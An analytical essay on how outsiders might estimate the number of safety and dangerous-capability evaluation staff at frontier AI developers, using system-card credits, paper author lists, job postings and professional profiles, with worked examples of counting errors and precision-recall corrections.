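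Both documents cover testing at length. The April report has more than 150 pages on biological and chemical risks, cyberattacks, loss of control and model behaviour, so many people must have been involved. It also shows that preparedness, red-teaming and alignment are in one team, which makes it harder to count core evaluation staff, since alignment staff may spend most of their time on training. The author line, though, is almost no help in estimating numbers. The July report cites the April one as "Meta Superintelligence Labs et al.", so a longer author entry may exist.

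Anyone using this method on Anthropic or xAI would first need to check whether each system card credits individuals. A citation under a company's name doesn't show whether the card names people. Meta's April report cites the Claude Opus 4.6 system card under Anthropic's name alone, but OpenAI also asks readers to cite the GPT-4o card as "OpenAI (2024)", and that card names hundreds of people. A list of names from xAI would add little for 2025, when its safety team had only two or three members, according to the Washington Post's sources.

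Some documents from 2025 and 2026 still name contributors, but the OpenAI, Gemma and Meta lists no longer show who did which task. Outsiders can use a long alphabetical list to confirm that someone they know of from another source worked on a release, but not to count the people credited with evaluation work.

### Author lists of research papers

Research papers seem to solve this problem, since a paper about testing for dangerous capabilities names people who worked on such tests. OpenAI's MLE-bench, which measures how well models do machine-learning engineering, and Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* are obvious places to begin. The procedure, much the same as for a system card, is to collect the papers, keep the authors who list the developer as their employer, merge different spellings of the same name across papers, and count.

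Papers identify the people who built a test better than those who run it. Meta's April report includes MLE-bench scores for Muse Spark in its section on loss of control, next to results from stealth tests that Google DeepMind designed. The people at Meta who ran these tests and checked the records of the attempts did evaluation work without writing either benchmark. Conversely, a benchmark author may have moved to another team by the time a dozen companies are using the benchmark. Author lists therefore record who once designed a test, and if they are used to count evaluators, the developers that rely most on other people's benchmarks will appear to have the fewest.

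Affiliations cause a different kind of error. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compares research on AI safety with research on AI ethics, and one of its two authors lists both Carnegie Mellon University and Google DeepMind as affiliations. A program that searched safety papers for Google DeepMind affiliations could count this person among the company's evaluation staff, although the paper doesn't test a model for danger and the page doesn't show how the author's time was divided. The reader has to check the paper's subject as well as its affiliations, and put people with two employers in the doubtful group.

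Outside co-authors need to be counted with the same care as outside red-teamers. In July 2025 Anthropic posted cyber evaluations of two Claude 4 models that it had carried out with an outside partner, Pattern Labs. Counting everyone who worked on them would add Pattern Labs' staff to Anthropic's, but excluding all joint work would leave out the Anthropic staff who took part.

Anthropic's Frontier Red Team publishes much of its work as posts on its own website. The index shows titles, dates and summaries but no authors, and Anthropic notes there that other teams occasionally post too. A headcount would therefore mean opening every post and working out which team each author belonged to. Of the six posts from June to November 2025, three are about cyberattacks or cyber competitions and one is about biological risks. In another, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's office, and in the last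 it helped staff control a robot dog. Taking part in the robot dog experiment does not make those staff evaluators.

Developers also leave much of their safety work unpublished, as Shah and Farquhar's team at Google DeepMind does. Papers are therefore much more useful for finding researchers whom system cards don't name than for judging a team's size.

### How Delaney, Guest and Williams collected company papers

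An outsider using papers needs a rule for deciding which ones belong to a company. The best documented rule comes from *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024). The study counted papers, not staff, to show which kinds of safety research Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were publishing, so that other funders could avoid duplicating it.

They included papers released between January 2022 and July 2024 that were relevant to what they called safe AI development, meaning research that helps to build systems unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The company also had to have published the paper on its website, or the first author had to have listed the company as an affiliation.

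Delaney and colleagues went through the posts on the three companies' websites by hand. They also wrote a program to search a large preprint server for papers with certain safety terms in the title and a first author from one of the companies. They then read the titles and abstracts of the papers it found, and sometimes the whole paper, to decide which to keep.

This left 80 papers, which Delaney and colleagues sorted into categories by hand, changing some assignments after a language model checked them. They put each paper only in the category that fit it best. The largest category, improving the human feedback that companies use in training, had 31 papers. Safety evaluations had nine, or 11%. The researchers defined this category as assessing whether a system has dangerous capabilities, to inform decisions about safeguards and release, which is almost exactly what evaluation staff do.

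The three companies published only nine evaluation papers in 31 months, although all of them were running evaluations before major releases. Three papers on whether models seek power and one on models deliberately built to be deceptive were counted in other categories, and including them would bring the total to 13. These low totals don't show that the companies had few evaluators, because much of their evaluation work appears in system cards and blog posts, which the count excluded.

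Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out unpublished research and anything that companies share in another form. They suggest that safety research might go unpublished because a technique could also make models more capable and so help competitors, because foreign governments might learn from it, or because nobody wants to spend the time writing a paper. They considered each company's incentives partly to allow for this.

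Their rule on first authors works well for counting papers but would distort a count of people. If an academic leads a paper with eight OpenAI staff as co-authors, the collection leaves out the paper and all eight staff unless OpenAI puts the paper on its website. But it includes a paper with one OpenAI employee as first author and ten academics as co-authors. Anyone adapting the collection for a headcount would do better to include every paper with at least one author from the company and count only those authors.

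Counting the papers would still not give the number of people. If one company published three evaluation papers, each with ten of its own staff as authors, there could be 10 to 30 different authors, depending on how much the lists overlapped. The searcher has to extract and merge the names, as with a system card.

Counts also depend on how company boundaries are drawn. Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI groups, in April 2023, and Delaney and colleagues counted Brain's work only from then on. Their collection would exclude a safety paper that a Brain researcher published in March 2023 but include one published in May. A headcount using the same rule would show new staff that spring, although none of them had changed employer. The study also leaves out Meta, Microsoft and the rest of Google, and it gives no figures for xAI.

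A coding mistake can easily distort such a collection. An early version of Delaney and colleagues' program wrongly excluded some relevant papers, and they published a corrected paper on 25 September 2024, with an apology and an account of the problem. Their code and list of papers are public, so outsiders can check them for other mistakes. A private count of names would be just as prone to mistakes, and outsiders would be much less likely to find them.

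Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh later assembled 1,780 safety papers up to 9 July 2025, more than 20 times as many as Delaney and colleagues. They added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers to an earlier set of peer-reviewed work, because new safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts long before a journal publishes it. They did not set out to count staff, and their collection is not limited to companies. Using it to count evaluations staff would mean separating developers' employees from academics and then finding the few papers that report tests for dangerous capabilities.

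## Job postings as a measure of hiring

Contributor lists name people who worked on a model that a company has already released. Job postings can give an earlier sign of how an evaluation team is changing, because a company usually advertises a role before anyone starts the work. However, a posting shows only that the company wanted to fill a certain job on a certain date, not that it hired anyone.

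A company can hire five people from one listing, or take it down without hiring anyone. It can also hire people it never advertised for, such as a researcher a manager already knows or a contractor who joins the payroll. Postings usually miss employees who move into evaluation work from another team. If the company advertises such a job and fills it internally, an outsider will probably mistake the transfer for an outside hire.

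### The staff accounting identity

A team's headcount can only change in a few ways, and they fit on one line:

staff next year = staff now + outside hires + transfers in − departures

Transfers in are people who come from other teams at the same company. Departures include people who leave the company and people who move to other work inside it. If a hypothetical team of 40 makes ten outside hires in a year, takes in five people from other teams and loses seven, it ends the year with 48. Job postings provide evidence only about the ten outside hires. Even a correct count of those hires would not show whether the team had grown, since with no transfers in and 15 departures it would have shrunk to 35.

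Job postings do not directly show how many people a company hired. In a hypothetical example, a company publishes 12 evaluation postings in a year, fills between 50% and 90% of them, and hires one to three people from each one it fills. The lowest estimate is 12 × 0.5 × 1, or 6 hires, and the highest is 12 × 0.9 × 3, or about 32. A middle guess of 70% and two people gives about 17. Most of the uncertainty here comes from the number of hires per filled posting, which varies by a factor of three, while the share of postings filled varies by a factor of 1.8. Finding out how many positions a posting covers is therefore more useful than finding out whether the company filled it.

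Transfers and departures widen the range further. If the team started with 20 people, gained two to five by transfer and lost three to six, it would end the year with between 22 and 54.

### Epoch AI's count of open roles

*What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, covers the roles open in early March 2026 at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Sales and related work made up 31% at Anthropic and 28% at OpenAI, up from 17% and 18% a year earlier.

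The percentages don't give the number of research listings, but OpenAI's can be estimated roughly. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 OpenAI roles in chip development and put them at 3% of its list. Allowing for rounding, the whole list had between 600 and 840 roles, so the 7% for research comes to roughly 40 to 60 listings.

Denain and Hutcheson acknowledge the limits of their data. Job postings show the roles a company is trying to fill, not its current staff, so a team with 20 openings could be large and growing or might not exist yet. One listing for a research engineer might lead to one hire, ten hires or none. They also gave no figure for the previous year's share of research roles, and that share can fall while the number of research roles rises. If a company advertises 100 research roles out of 500 one year and 120 out of 1,000 the next, the share falls from 20% to 12% even though the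 company is looking for more researchers.

The study has no category for evaluation roles. Companies advertise these roles under research and other departments, so the research share can't be treated as an upper limit on their number. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, for example, belongs to its policy organisation.

On OpenAI's own careers list, the relevant roles are scattered across several teams. On 20 November 2026 the list had 853 jobs, each with a team label. Only one was labelled Preparedness, and it was for an engineer to work on cyber safeguards. Twelve came under Safety Systems, four under Alignment, three under Model Policy and two, both red-team jobs, under Intelligence & Investigations. These 22 listings, 2.6% of the total, roughly match the groups Kolter had in mind when he testified that about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. A broad count would also include the 17 Trust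 & Safety listings, some of them for fraud and privacy analysts, which would bring the total to at least 39, or 4.6%.

Some relevant jobs are listed under labels unrelated to safety. "Data Scientist, Preparedness" is under Data Science, and "Engineering Manager, Preparedness" is under Core Product & Platform. Searching job titles for keywords doesn't solve the problem. The string "eval" appears in four titles, one of which is for a research role on the safety of AI agents. The others are for an engineer who evaluates ChatGPT as a learning product, an operations analyst in Trust & Safety, and a search-engine researcher, whose title matches because "retrieval" contains "eval".

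The number of job postings isn't the number of open positions. OpenAI listed the same engineering job on child safety tools three times, but listed its cyber red-team job once with three locations. Removing duplicate titles would still leave two postings for the child safety job, because one of its three titles ends in "(London)", and it would not show whether the cyber job has one opening or several.

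A person can instead filter the roles by hand, as the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours does for its job board. On 27 March 2026, its *Anthropic* page listed 38 open roles in AI safety, policy and security. That is closer to a broad count than Epoch's research share, but it includes security roles that protect the company's own systems, and it depends on which jobs 80,000 Hours chose to list.

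### Turning postings into employment

In *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used job postings to estimate how many people in the United States build AI systems. They wanted to separate this group from the many more people who use AI tools in other work.

The sample contained 56,000 US postings, some drawn at random from all jobs and some from those that mentioned AI or machine learning, so that it would include enough relevant cases. Experts read 1,023 of them and labelled 230 as AI development. They counted a posting as AI development if the role clearly contributed directly to building AI systems. If the contribution was uncertain, they counted it only when the role clearly required specialised AI skills.

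The same rule would work for evaluation roles if it referred to dangerous capability tests instead of AI systems. It would include a programme manager who runs the testing schedule but writes no code, and leave out an engineer with excellent AI skills who builds a shopping feature.

Labelling tens of thousands of postings by hand would have taken too long, so Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wrote more than 60 rough rules. Some were based on wording, so the phrase "build machine learning pipelines" counted towards AI development and a job title such as "attorney" counted against it. Other rules used a language model to judge the duties. Software then gave each posting a provisional label based on where the rules agreed and disagreed. The researchers trained a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, on 50,000 postings with these labels.

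They tested it on 108 hand-labelled postings. For AI development roles they reported a precision of 86.0% (the share of flagged postings that belonged) and a recall of 95.6% (the share of postings that belonged that the classifier flagged). Their text says the test set had 45 AI development postings, but their results table says 63. Only 45 reproduces the percentages, with the classifier finding 43 of them and wrongly flagging seven other postings, so the table has probably swapped the counts for the two groups. These estimates are fairly uncertain because the sample is small, and the same error rates would matter more in a search for roles as rare as evaluation.

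The classifier found about 1.6 million AI development postings between January 2010 and February 2026. CSET's older method, which used a far broader definition based on occupation alone, found 80 million over the same period.

Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita estimated how many people work in AI development by multiplying the share of each occupation's postings that were for AI development by the number of people employed in that occupation. For example, 52% of postings for data scientists over the whole period were for AI development, so if 100,000 people worked as data scientists (an invented figure), the estimate for that occupation would be 52,000. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 people in March 2026.

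The method assumes that AI development makes up the same share of an occupation's current jobs as of its advertised jobs. The researchers cite earlier studies in support but acknowledge that nobody has tested this directly for AI roles. The assumption is reasonable for a national estimate, because one employer's unusual hiring has little effect among thousands of employers.

Estimating a team's size from its share of job postings fails for one team at one company, because teams grow at different speeds. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and 50 research postings, five of them for evaluations. The method would put the evaluation team at a tenth of all researchers, or 100 people. But the company might have 15 evaluators and want to grow that team by a third, while growing the rest of its research staff by under 5%. The estimate would then be almost seven times the true number. It would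 also be unstable, since one evaluation posting more or less would change it by about 20 people.

An outsider also needs the number of people employed in each occupation, which companies don't publish. At Anthropic, an outsider couldn't get it from job titles either. According to Anthropic's *Join the team*, research and engineering hires all have the title "Member of Technical Staff", so evaluators have the same title as the people who train the models.

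### Evaluation postings from 2023 to 2026

Individual postings contain details that totals leave out, including what a team does and whom it wants. They seldom give the number of seats.

When OpenAI launched its Preparedness team in 2023, an employee posting on the Effective Altruism Forum as leopold named its leader and two early members. A commenter pointed out openings for a national security threat researcher and a research engineer, and presumed that OpenAI wanted several people for each. Adding two or three hires per listing to the three people named would give a total of seven to nine, while adding one per listing would give five.

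The research engineer role also shows that a team can move while the job stays the same. An early version, preserved as Rise Careers' *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, placed the team directly under OpenAI's chief technology officer. A later version, OpenAI's *Research Engineer, Preparedness*, placed it in Safety Systems. An outsider counting by department could have mistaken the existing role, now under a different executive, for a new evaluation role in Safety Systems.

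OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* listing is one of the few that clearly cover a single job. It offered $555,000 a year plus equity to someone who would build capability evaluations, set out how models might cause harm, and coordinate safeguards. OpenAI wanted deep technical expertise in machine learning, AI safety, evaluations, security or a related field, along with experience designing or running rigorous evaluations and leading technical teams or projects. The only information about the team's size is the description "small, high-impact", which could mean eight people or 30.

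A copy of OpenAI's *Head of Preparedness* (2025) on another job site dates the posting to 18 December 2025. CIOL (2025) reported that Altman announced the vacancy on 27 December, and SiliconANGLE (2025) covered it the next day. This nine-day delay hardly matters to an annual count, but the press rarely covers junior evaluation roles, which is a larger problem for a count that relies on press reports.

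OpenAI's 2026 listings suggest that only some of the people who join its Preparedness team do testing. The listing for *Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety*, which concerns AI that improves itself, divides the team's work into measurement, mitigation and coordination. *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* is a role on the same team, but the title suggests building safeguards. *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* fits the definition of evaluation staff much better, since the person hired would be responsible for the scientific validity of the company's capability evaluations. In that listing OpenAI was looking for "exceptional research engineers", and the plural hints at more than one opening, though it could just be standard recruiting language.

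Other teams at OpenAI want people who would spend part of their time on evaluations. One job title, *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations*, combines training with evaluations. In another listing, OpenAI was "building a misalignment research team", with evaluations as one of the team's four areas of work. This is an example of an opening on a team that was still taking shape, a possibility Denain and Hutcheson raised. Counting each of these hires as half an FTE would be a guess, but probably a better one than counting them as one or zero.

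Postings can be compared with headcounts for Anthropic's Frontier Red Team. *Come and work with me on Anthropic's Frontier Red Team* (Heaton, 2025) linked to seven openings in February 2025. Two were for building and running evaluations, two for autonomy research, two for biosecurity and one for cybersecurity. The team grew by about four, from 11 people in December 2024 to about 15 in September 2025. If Anthropic hired one person from each listing and nobody transferred in, about three people left. If it filled only three of the seven, at least one person must have arrived some other way. Anthropic probably didn't hire three people from every listing, even allowing for the rounded later headcount, because that would mean 21 hires and about 17 departures from a team of that size.

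Anthropic aimed some of its listings at people from outside AI research. The listing for *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)* required strong software engineering skills but no previous AI research or expertise in a specific risk. RSP is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to test results. Heaton likewise recommended the job to generalist engineers with an interest in AI.

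The 2026 listings are more specialised. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Frontier Red Team (Cyber)* was for people with deep expertise in cybersecurity, and its *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* was for people with experience building AI agents. These are different jobs from the 2025 one, so they don't prove that Anthropic raised its requirements. The listings also describe the people a company hoped to attract, who may differ from those it hired.

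People hired for autonomy would still design evaluations, but they would now also build defensive agents and connect Claude to robots. A core count that includes the whole Frontier Red Team would therefore be a less accurate estimate of the number of evaluators in 2026 than in early 2025, even if the team were the same size.

The cyber listing covers engineers and scientists at both ordinary and senior levels, with a salary range of $320,000 to $850,000, so it could easily have led to several hires. Another listing, Anthropic's *Lead, Frontier Red Team*, is for someone who would "hire and lead" a team of cybersecurity researchers and programme managers. The same role appeared in July 2026 on Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, with a salary of $485,000 to $690,000. It counts as one seat for that year, but it implies others that Anthropic might advertise separately.

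Google DeepMind and Meta are harder to study through job postings. By July 2026 much of DeepMind's frontier safety work had spread across Google, so a search would have to cover Google's vacancies too. Denain and Hutcheson had the same difficulty with sales, since Google's existing sales organisation handles Gemini and DeepMind's job postings contain little about it. They published no figures for Meta. Meta credits its preparedness, red-teaming and alignment work to a single team, so an outsider would have to classify each vacancy there by its duties.

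### Careers pages as a time series

A careers page shows only current listings, but web archives and job sites keep older copies. An outsider can put these copies in date order and extract each listing's title, team label, location and identification number. They can then match listings between copies, preferably by number, because companies edit and reuse titles. A listing that is missing from one copy but appears in the next counts as an opening, and one that disappears counts as a closing.

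The data behind a job board can show exactly when a job was first posted. The record for Anthropic's *Red Team Engineer, Safeguards* (2026) gives a first publication date of 10 July, an update on 21 August, a requisition number and a department. Someone who had only the update date would place the opening six weeks late. The engineer would look for ways to abuse Anthropic's products, including payment fraud, so despite "red team" in the title, the role belongs in the broad count and only partly, if at all, in a count of people who test for dangerous capabilities.

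Without such records, the archived copies only put limits on how long a role was open. Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed Frontier Red Team roles in autonomy and hardware on 7 March 2026. It listed the cyber role on 4, 10 and 23 April, so that role stayed open for at least 19 days. It may have opened well before the first date and closed long after the last. A role's absence from a copy is weaker evidence than its presence, since an archive may save only part of a page.

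Readers can check dated copies of individual OpenAI listings against the full list of 20 November. The copies include one for a general research role, *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026), and two for narrower roles, *Data Scientist, Preparedness* and *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*.

| OpenAI listing | Date of posting or copy | On the list of 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Head of Preparedness | Posted 18 December 2025 | No |
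| Researcher, Preparedness | Posted 21 January 2026 | No |
| Data Scientist, Preparedness | June 2026 | Yes |
| Researcher, Recursive Self-Improvement Safety | June 2026 | Yes |
| Researcher, Misalignment Research | June 2026 | No |
| Threat Modeler, Preparedness | July 2026 | No |
| Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks | August 2026 | No |
| Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations | August 2026 | Yes |
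| Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations | September 2026 | Yes |

Five of the nine listings were gone by November, but OpenAI may have made more or fewer than five hires. It may have hired several people through some listings and withdrawn others, possibly because of the reorganisation of Preparedness that the press reported in August. It could also have replaced a listing with a similar one under a new title. The four remaining listings may already have led to hires, if OpenAI left them open to find more people.

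A listing's locations or label can change while it stays posted. In June OpenAI offered the self-improvement role in San Francisco and London, but by November it offered only San Francisco. Either it had hired someone in London or it no longer wanted to. OpenAI listed its *Safety Transparency Editor, Safety Systems* under Marketing in July and under Safety Systems in November, so a count by label would show a new safety role when OpenAI had only moved an existing one.

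The November list also weakly supports OpenAI's denial that it disbanded Preparedness in July. Almost four months later, the company was still using the name as a team label and in two job titles, but a company can leave an old name on its vacancies long after a team has changed.

A time series of job postings is most useful for showing when a developer's hiring plans change. If a developer opens several biology evaluation roles in one quarter after having none, it has probably decided to expand that work, however many people it ends up hiring. Estimating the number of hires also requires an estimate of hires per listing, which an outsider could get by matching closed listings to people who later describe the same job in their professional profiles.

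## Professional profiles and web searches for staff

Professional profiles show who claims to be doing the work that job postings advertise. Most are on LinkedIn, a networking site where members post their own job histories. An outsider could in principle list everyone at a developer, pick out the evaluation staff and count them, but the errors in these steps can be much larger than the team itself.

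### The Glass.ai estimate

Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg Opinion, wanted to know how many people worked on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. The companies declined to tell her, so she asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, to find out. She published the result on 18 March 2026 in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, which the Indian newspaper Mint reprinted in full.

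Glass.ai used software to collect LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources, and searched them for staff doing safety-related work, such as aligning AI tools with human values, keeping them secure and preventing them from harming users' mental health. Olson wanted to give the companies the benefit of the doubt, so the search also included people with vague titles such as "member of technical staff", safety fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws.

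It found 373 people working full time on safety at the four companies, at most 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Anthropic had 119 of them, leaving 254 at the other three, for which Olson gave no separate figures.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that her estimates were too low, but again declined to provide their own. Anthropic said that the estimate of 119 "materially understates" the number of its people "whose day job is reducing risks from advanced AI", and that safety was part of all its key teams. OpenAI said it had large and growing safety teams, and Google DeepMind said people across the company contributed. xAI did not reply. Olson suggested that safety might not be the priority the companies claim, since she had to rely on a web search. That is a weak inference, because a company could also want to hide its staffing from competitors or attackers. But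 without the companies' own figures, nobody can check whether the estimates are too low.

The 373 covers people in any kind of safety role, so it would be a very poor estimate of evaluation staff. Anthropic's 119 is about eight times the 15 researchers Logan Graham listed on the Frontier Red Team three months earlier.

As a broad count, Glass.ai's figure is probably too low. The companies had an obvious reason to object to it, but Olson also expected the search to have missed relevant staff, and Kolter's testimony in May suggests the same. If 200 of the 254 people Glass.ai found outside Anthropic worked at OpenAI, only 54 would be left for Google DeepMind and xAI. Two of Google DeepMind's safety teams alone had 30 to 50 members in August 2024 and were growing quickly, so Glass.ai probably found fewer than 200 people at OpenAI. Including bug bounty participants inflates the figure, since most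 are outsiders who belong in none of the three counts, but Olson did not say how many there were.

McAleese's narrower definition gives a far smaller number. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, he put OpenAI at 15 FTE.

### Finding a company's employees

The search starts with a list of everyone who works at the company, but the number of staff is uncertain. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that in August 2025 LinkedIn showed about 6,500 people each at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 3,000 at xAI and 2,000 at Anthropic, a total of 18,000. Seven months later, Glass.ai's total for the same four companies was just over 11,000. The 373 safety staff would be 3.4% of the smaller total and 2.1% of the larger.

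LinkedIn's totals depend on what its members enter, so they can include contractors and people who have left. Olson put Google DeepMind's workforce at about 4,000, which is 2,500 below the LinkedIn figure. People Data Labs, a company that sells such data, notes that private firms don't have to publish their headcount and that small choices about how to count profiles can greatly change the total.

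There are two main ways to get the profiles, and Schons and colleagues used both. LinkedIn's paid search tool is up to date, but it allows only simple filters and keywords, and it rounds large totals. Bright Data, a data broker, sold them copies of full profiles that a language model could read, but some were out of date. When the broker's number of profiles for a company differed from LinkedIn's total by more than a factor of three, they discarded the language models' results for that company.

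Researchers can also count people without seeing any profiles. Advertisers on LinkedIn choose an audience by employer, job title, skill or location, and before they pay, the site shows them roughly how many members match. *A Practical Guide to LinkedIn Advertising Reach Data for Social Science* (Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo, 2026) explains how to use these totals for research. The totals have the advantage of identifying nobody, but they are rounded and limited to LinkedIn's own categories. They could help to check a developer's total staff, but are much too coarse to pick out a team of 15.

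### Members of technical staff

Stausholm and Garcia-Bernardo recommend searching by job title, because many people list skills that they don't use at work. This doesn't work at companies that give most of their staff the same title. At Anthropic, even the co-founders are members of technical staff, according to Trevor Lasn's *Anthropic's Member of Technical Staff (MTS) Title Explained*. OpenAI uses the title too. Its president, Greg Brockman, explained in 2023 that the company did not want to "bucket people into researchers and engineers", according to 1001rss' *Workday exec trades CTO title for 'member of technical staff' role*, a copy of a Business Insider article.

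Suppose two colleagues both work full-time on cyber evaluations. One lists "Member of Technical Staff, building cyber evaluations" on her profile, and the other lists only "Member of Technical Staff". A search can find the first but can't distinguish the second from an engineer who works on billing. Including everyone with the title would bring in most of the company, but excluding them all would miss most of the evaluators.

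When a profile gives only a general job title, the searcher has to look for other evidence, such as a personal website, a conference biography or a paper about an evaluation. People who publish or speak in public are therefore easier to find. If seven people on a team of 15 give only a general title and there is no other public evidence of their work, even a perfect classifier can find only eight.

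Schons and colleagues compared methods for identifying people able to do machine-learning research. Two reviewers rated 585 profiles by hand and judged that 153 qualified. One keyword filter, whose search terms included "evals" and "interpretability", found 46 of the 153 and wrongly flagged eight of the other 432. Of the language models tested, a version of GPT-5 mini found the most, 116, but wrongly flagged 51 of the others.

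Glass.ai's *How our AI research capability works* describes a general process in which software collects data, the client reviews a first sample, and automatic checks remove anomalies. The firm claims "state-of-the-art precision" but gives no error rates. Olson didn't report error rates for the safety count either, or say what evidence linked a member of technical staff to safety work.

### People who have left or just arrived

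Profiles also go out of date. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced in May 2026 that he was joining Anthropic. According to the newsletter article *All at One Company*, he had not updated his LinkedIn profile since working at Tesla. A LinkedIn search for current Anthropic employees would therefore miss him. He isn't known as an evaluator, but evaluators can neglect their profiles too, and few of them make the news when they change jobs.

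When people update their profiles late, a headcount misses recent joiners and includes recent leavers. Suppose a team of 20 gains six people and loses six every year, and everyone takes six months to update their profile. On an average day, three people who have left still appear to be on the team, and three who have joined do not. The headcount of 20 is correct, but three of the names are wrong. If the team instead gains 12 a year and loses six, six joiners are missing and three leavers remain, so the count is three too low.

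People may announce a new job sooner than they remove an old one, particularly if they leave to take time off, which would raise the count. The search date also matters. The head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team quit in February 2026, the month before Olson's column appeared, and a search of older copies of profiles would have included him.

To catch these cases, a searcher can compare copies of a profile saved on different dates and look for a more recent paper, talk or announcement that lists a different employer. If the evidence conflicts, the person belongs in the doubtful group.

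### Correcting the count for mistakes

Any search will include some people wrongly and miss others. If the searcher knows how often each happens, a short formula corrects the total:

true number ≈ flagged × precision / recall

Multiplying the number of people a search flags by its precision removes those flagged by mistake, and dividing by its recall adds back those it missed. If a search flags 100 people with a precision of 80% and a recall of 50%, 80 of them are correct matches, and the true number is about 160.

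The number of safety staff at the four companies could be well above or below the raw count of 373, depending on precision and recall. It would be about 500 with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%, about 840 with 90% and 40%, and about 280 with 60% and 80%. All of these rates are guesses. The companies' objection amounts to a claim that recall was much lower than precision, which is plausible but unproven.

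The formula is also much less useful for small groups. Suppose 15 of a developer's 5,000 employees are evaluation staff. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita's classifier for AI development jobs had a recall of 95.6% and wrongly flagged 11.1% of the other postings. These rates are only an illustration, because the classifier read job postings, not profiles. A classifier with the same rates would find about 14 of the 15 evaluators, but it would also wrongly flag about 553 of the 4,985 other employees.

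| Group searched | People who belong | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 job postings in the original test | 45 | 43 | 7 | 86% |
| 200 safety staff | 15 | 14 | About 21 | 41% |
| 5,000 employees | 15 | 14 | About 553 | 2.5% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but precision drops sharply because there are many more people to flag by mistake. Putting the 86% from the original test into the formula would give 567 × 0.86 / 0.956, or about 510 evaluation staff, which is 34 times the true number.

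There is a version of the formula that avoids precision and uses the share of other people wrongly flagged, which should be steadier from one group to another:

true number ≈ (flagged − share wrongly flagged × all employees) / (recall − share wrongly flagged)

With the rates above, this gives 14, which is almost right. But if the searcher assumed that the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of the others instead of 11.1%, the answer would be 78, and at 12% it would be minus 39. The 11.1% comes from only seven mistakes in 63 postings, so the true rate could reasonably be anywhere between about 5% and 21%. That range is too wide to give a useful estimate for a group of 15 people.

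The classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 350 non-evaluators if even half of the people it flags are to be evaluators. Showing that it was this accurate would take a test on about 1,000 non-evaluators with no mistakes.

It is faster to have the classifier make a shortlist and a person check it. At three minutes each, 567 profiles would take about 28 hours. The searcher can also start with a smaller group in which evaluators are more common, such as known safety staff. Among 200 safety staff, the same classifier would flag only 35 people, 14 of them correctly. Neither method helps with an evaluator whose profile contains only a title, and the smaller group would leave out anyone doing evaluations outside the safety teams.

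### Looking for researchers among 3.3 million consultants

The rarity problem was harder for Schons and colleagues, who wanted to estimate how many people at consulting firms could do machine-learning research, in case those people could help with AI safety. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403, which together had about 3.27 million employees. Their median estimate was 1,121 researchers, or about one employee in 2,900. Under their model, there was an 80% chance that the true number was between 252 and 3,165.

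They combined three keyword filters with three language models and used the 585 hand-rated profiles to measure how often each was wrong. They also measured how often the six made the same mistake, because agreement among them is weaker evidence when their errors have a common cause. Together the six found 79% of the qualified people in the test and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the rest. Wrongly flagging 7.4% of 3.27 million people would produce more than 240,000 mistakes.

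To avoid this, Schons and colleagues estimated the probability that each employee was such a researcher. They first assumed that these researchers made up 10% of staff at firms with fewer than 100 employees, 5% at firms with up to 1,000, 1% at firms with up to 10,000 and 0.1% at larger ones. They raised the probability if several methods flagged an employee's profile and lowered it if none did. To produce the interval, they repeated the calculation 1,000 times with resampled data and different draws from the assumptions.

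The results for AI developers depend heavily on the starting assumption. The model estimated that nine of Anthropic's 2,000 employees were machine-learning researchers, with an interval of 1 to 26. Schons and colleagues called this implausibly low and explained that they had calibrated the assumptions for consultancies. They also had only keyword counts for Anthropic, not full profiles, and they halved estimates made this way. They assumed that 1% of employees were machine-learning researchers, which would be 20 people at Anthropic, or ten after halving. The estimate of nine is therefore close to what the assumptions alone would give, although even the narrowest keyword filter had flagged 76 people at the company.

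Full profiles helped less than one might expect. Schons and colleagues treated their estimate of 96 researchers at OpenAI as a success because it was much higher than their estimates for clothing companies and museums. But that looks too low for an AI developer with 6,500 staff, and the three language models had each flagged between 397 and 845 people there.

The upper end of the main interval is more than 12 times its lower end, even though two reviewers had rated hundreds of profiles by hand and six methods had classified the rest. For the 23 consultancies with between 1,000 and 9,999 staff, the size range that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimate was 154 people, with an interval of 32 to 446. With intervals this wide, an outsider who claims from profiles alone to know a developer's number of evaluation staff to within 20% is almost certainly overconfident.

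A narrow interval doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. The model estimated that Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec with 872 people on LinkedIn, had zero researchers, with an interval of zero to zero. The interval covered only the kinds of error that Schons and colleagues had built into the model, and it didn't fully account for an assumption that didn't suit the organisation.

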